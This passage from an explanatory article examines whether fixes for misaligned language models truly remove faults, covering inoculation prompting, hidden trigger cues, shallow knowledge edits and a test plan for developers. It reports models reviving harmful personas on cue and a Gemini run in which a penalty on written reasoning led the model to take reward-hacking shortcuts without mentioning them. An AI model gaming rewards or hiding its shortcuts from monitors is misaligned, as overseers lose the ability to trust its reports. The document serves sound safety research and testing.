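Their rate of 0.41 per cent after corrective fine-tuning is small, about one misaligned answer in 250, and most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. A developer would need about 730 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one at that rate. But more misalignment can remain in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues point to Anthropic's study of reward hacking, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked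 as an agent.

### What a model learns under inoculation

Inoculation prompting means asking for the fault in the prompt during training and dropping the request afterwards. Researchers disagree about how this protects a model. One explanation is that the prompt accounts for the bad answers, so training changes the model's general character less. The other is conditionalisation, in which the model learns the fault as usual but shows it only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. Under either explanation, the model should behave well without the prompt.

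Restoring the training prompt is a poor test of whether a fault is gone or only hidden if the prompt itself asks for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. Malicious answers to that prompt might only show that the model follows instructions, so the researchers also tried harmless prompts, such as one describing a "maximally truth-seeking AI". These also led to misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

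Another experiment trained models on about 3,000 harmless examples, among them 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and were written in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave that name at most 1 per cent of the time without the prompt. With the prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100 per cent, so inoculation had made the fault worse in that context.

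Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also often triggered the persona. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but triggered the persona 90 per cent of the time in others, even though the training runs differed only in their random seed. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

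These results support conditionalisation, as does a small study by Joseph Bejjani, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, where the prompts that protected a model best also became the strongest triggers. But how the training data are made also matters. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, restoring the prompt produced misalignment 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the answers. With the self-written answers, harmless and opposite prompts no longer produced any misalignment.

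Adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The format may account for part of this drop, because keeping the reasoning tags but deleting the reasoning still reduced the rate to 6.3 per cent. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model reasons before answering and writes its own answers, which may help explain why inoculation worked well there.

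### A quarantine that leaked

If ordinary words can act as triggers, a developer could try inoculating with a word that no user will type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-weight model. They trained the model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well everywhere else. Then they fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt saying the model was in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

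The model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents or the new token. The rates for other kinds of misalignment were 17 and 41 per cent. Ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better and the other kinds of misalignment about as well.

The researchers then told the protected model that it was in some other mode, using ordinary English words instead of the token.

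| System prompt | Risky advice (%) | Other misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21 | 17 |
| "sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| "simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
| "quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

The word "quarantine" undid nearly all the protection. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0 and 2 per cent with all four prompts, so the words had no effect until the model had learned something harmful.

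O'Brien and colleagues also found evidence for both accounts of inoculation. The system prompts gave no protection without the documents, so changing the context was not enough by itself. But some protection remained when the documents described only a harmless habit in quarantine mode, such as relating every question to baking. On average, these documents reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and other misalignment by about 13. So the meaning of the context seems to matter, but part of the benefit may come simply from testing the model in a different context from the one used in training.

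A trigger can also come from a part of the data unrelated to the fault. In a reinforcement learning experiment, researchers rewarded the model both for giving risky advice and for following precise formatting instructions. Misalignment became partly tied to the instructions, and adding similar instructions to the test questions increased it.

Inoculation therefore seems to work partly by preventing a broad change and partly by making the change depend on a cue, in proportions that vary with the model, the prompt and the data. It is still useful, because a fault that needs a cue will usually appear less often. But good behaviour without the cue doesn't show that the model never learned the fault.

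### An edited fact that gives way to the old one

Factual edits can fail in a similar way. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the question. For example, a model edited to name a new US president may give the old name again after the text "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

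The tests on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 used three kinds of opening text: an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing the old answer. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model always gave the new answer to the plain question. But it returned to the old answer in 73 per cent of cases after the summary, 68 per cent after the repetition and 35 per cent after the opening question. The figures for ROME were 55, 62 and 38 per cent.

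These rates are much higher than a developer should expect for a typical edit, because the researchers built the test from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The results still show that edits with a perfect score on the standard test can fail often on difficult prompts.

To find out how the old answer returned, Xie and colleagues copied activations from a run with the opening text into a run without it. In the early layers, the text weakened the new fact at the subject's last token. In the late layers, the old answer overtook the new one, largely because certain attention heads added information about the old answer. Switching off the most prominent of these heads after a ROME edit reduced the old answer's average probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent. The old answer was still more likely,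 so these heads were only part of the cause.

This fits the earlier example of an edit that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" but leaves the stored 3 for "Seattle" in place. If a prompt that mentions Seattle makes later heads add another 3, the score for "Seattle" rises to 6 and the model gives the old answer. Nadaf's attempts to edit a persona out of the weights had a similar weakness, because adding a persona vector revived the misbehaviour as easily as before.

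However, all three kinds of opening text concern the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from a prompt. A developer could test for copying by mentioning a third city instead. If the model names that city just as often, copying is the more likely explanation. If only Seattle returns, the old fact probably still has some influence.

The same kind of route may bring back knowledge that a model was supposed to have unlearned. Under prompts that revived the unlearned answer, a smaller Llama model gave it an average probability of 54 per cent. Removing the most important tenth of the directions in the attention heads responsible reduced this to 29 per cent.

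### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A fault can also change form while its most visible sign becomes rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

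Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

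Someone who saw only the first figure would think the number of shortcuts had fallen from 100 to 39. But if the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, it rose from 100 to 126. In that case, the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The word count fell much faster than the number of mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model also discussed its remaining shortcuts in fewer or vaguer words.

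In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in the first run. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also affected how many shortcuts the model took.

Google gives the case as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The case also matters for testing. If a repair affects the sign that a developer uses to detect a fault, the developer needs a second measure that the repair does not affect. For shortcuts, the developer could check the finished work against tests that the model never saw.

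### A test plan

A developer can check a repair with five kinds of test. Each should compare the repaired model with both the original and the faulty one, because some prompts would make any model misbehave. Each also needs many answers, because even if none of 100 is faulty, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. It takes about 1,000 answers with no faults to lower that limit to 0.3 per cent.

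1. **Cues from the training context.** Put ordinary questions into the format, subject and system prompts of the examples found in Step 2. After inoculation, add the inoculation prompt, its opposite, and harmless prompts that share some of its words.
2. **Paraphrases.** Reword the questions on which the fault first appeared. For an edited fact, include prompts that mention the old answer, and others that mention a third answer as a control.
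3. **Long conversations.** Ask the same questions after many turns on other subjects, and during tasks in which the model uses tools.
4. **Light further training.** Fine-tune copies of the original and repaired models on a few of the bad examples and count how many each needs before the fault appears. In a separate run, train the repaired model on harmless data, as a customer might.
5. **The Step 1 measurements again.** Repeat the graded questions and the blind comparison of free-form answers, since the repair is itself a targeted fix and can have its own side effects.

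| Test | What a clean result makes less likely | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Training cues | A fault confined to the contexts tested | Triggers that nobody thought of |
| Paraphrases | A repair that covers only the original wording | A fault tied to a format or system prompt |
| Long conversations | A fault that appears only after many turns or during a task | Short prompts with an unusual cue |
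| Light further training | A fault that a little training would bring back | Relapse after longer training or on other data |
| Step 1 again | New side effects, and a fault that has moved to another tested behaviour | Rare changes, and behaviours outside the tests |

Direct evidence supports the first two tests. The case for testing in long conversations rests mainly on Anthropic's finding that misalignment persisted in agent tasks after it had disappeared from chat. The case for testing after further training comes partly from Soligo and colleagues, whose narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned when they removed the penalty and continued training.

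A quick relapse after further training is harder to interpret than a trigger. The repaired model has already been trained on the subject, so it may learn the bad answers faster for that reason alone. A third copy, trained earlier on good answers to the same prompts, would show how much familiarity contributes. If the repaired model starts giving bad answers much sooner than that copy, part of the fault has probably survived.

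Developers should also run these tests on the exact model they plan to release. In the Hitler experiment, the same cue had no effect on some training runs and a 90 per cent effect on others, so passing the tests on one run is weak evidence that the next will pass.

If a cue brings the fault back, the developer can add good examples containing that cue and train again. The cue is then no longer an independent test, because the model may have learned to behave well only when it sees that cue. The developer should therefore keep some cues out of the training data and use them to test the new repair.
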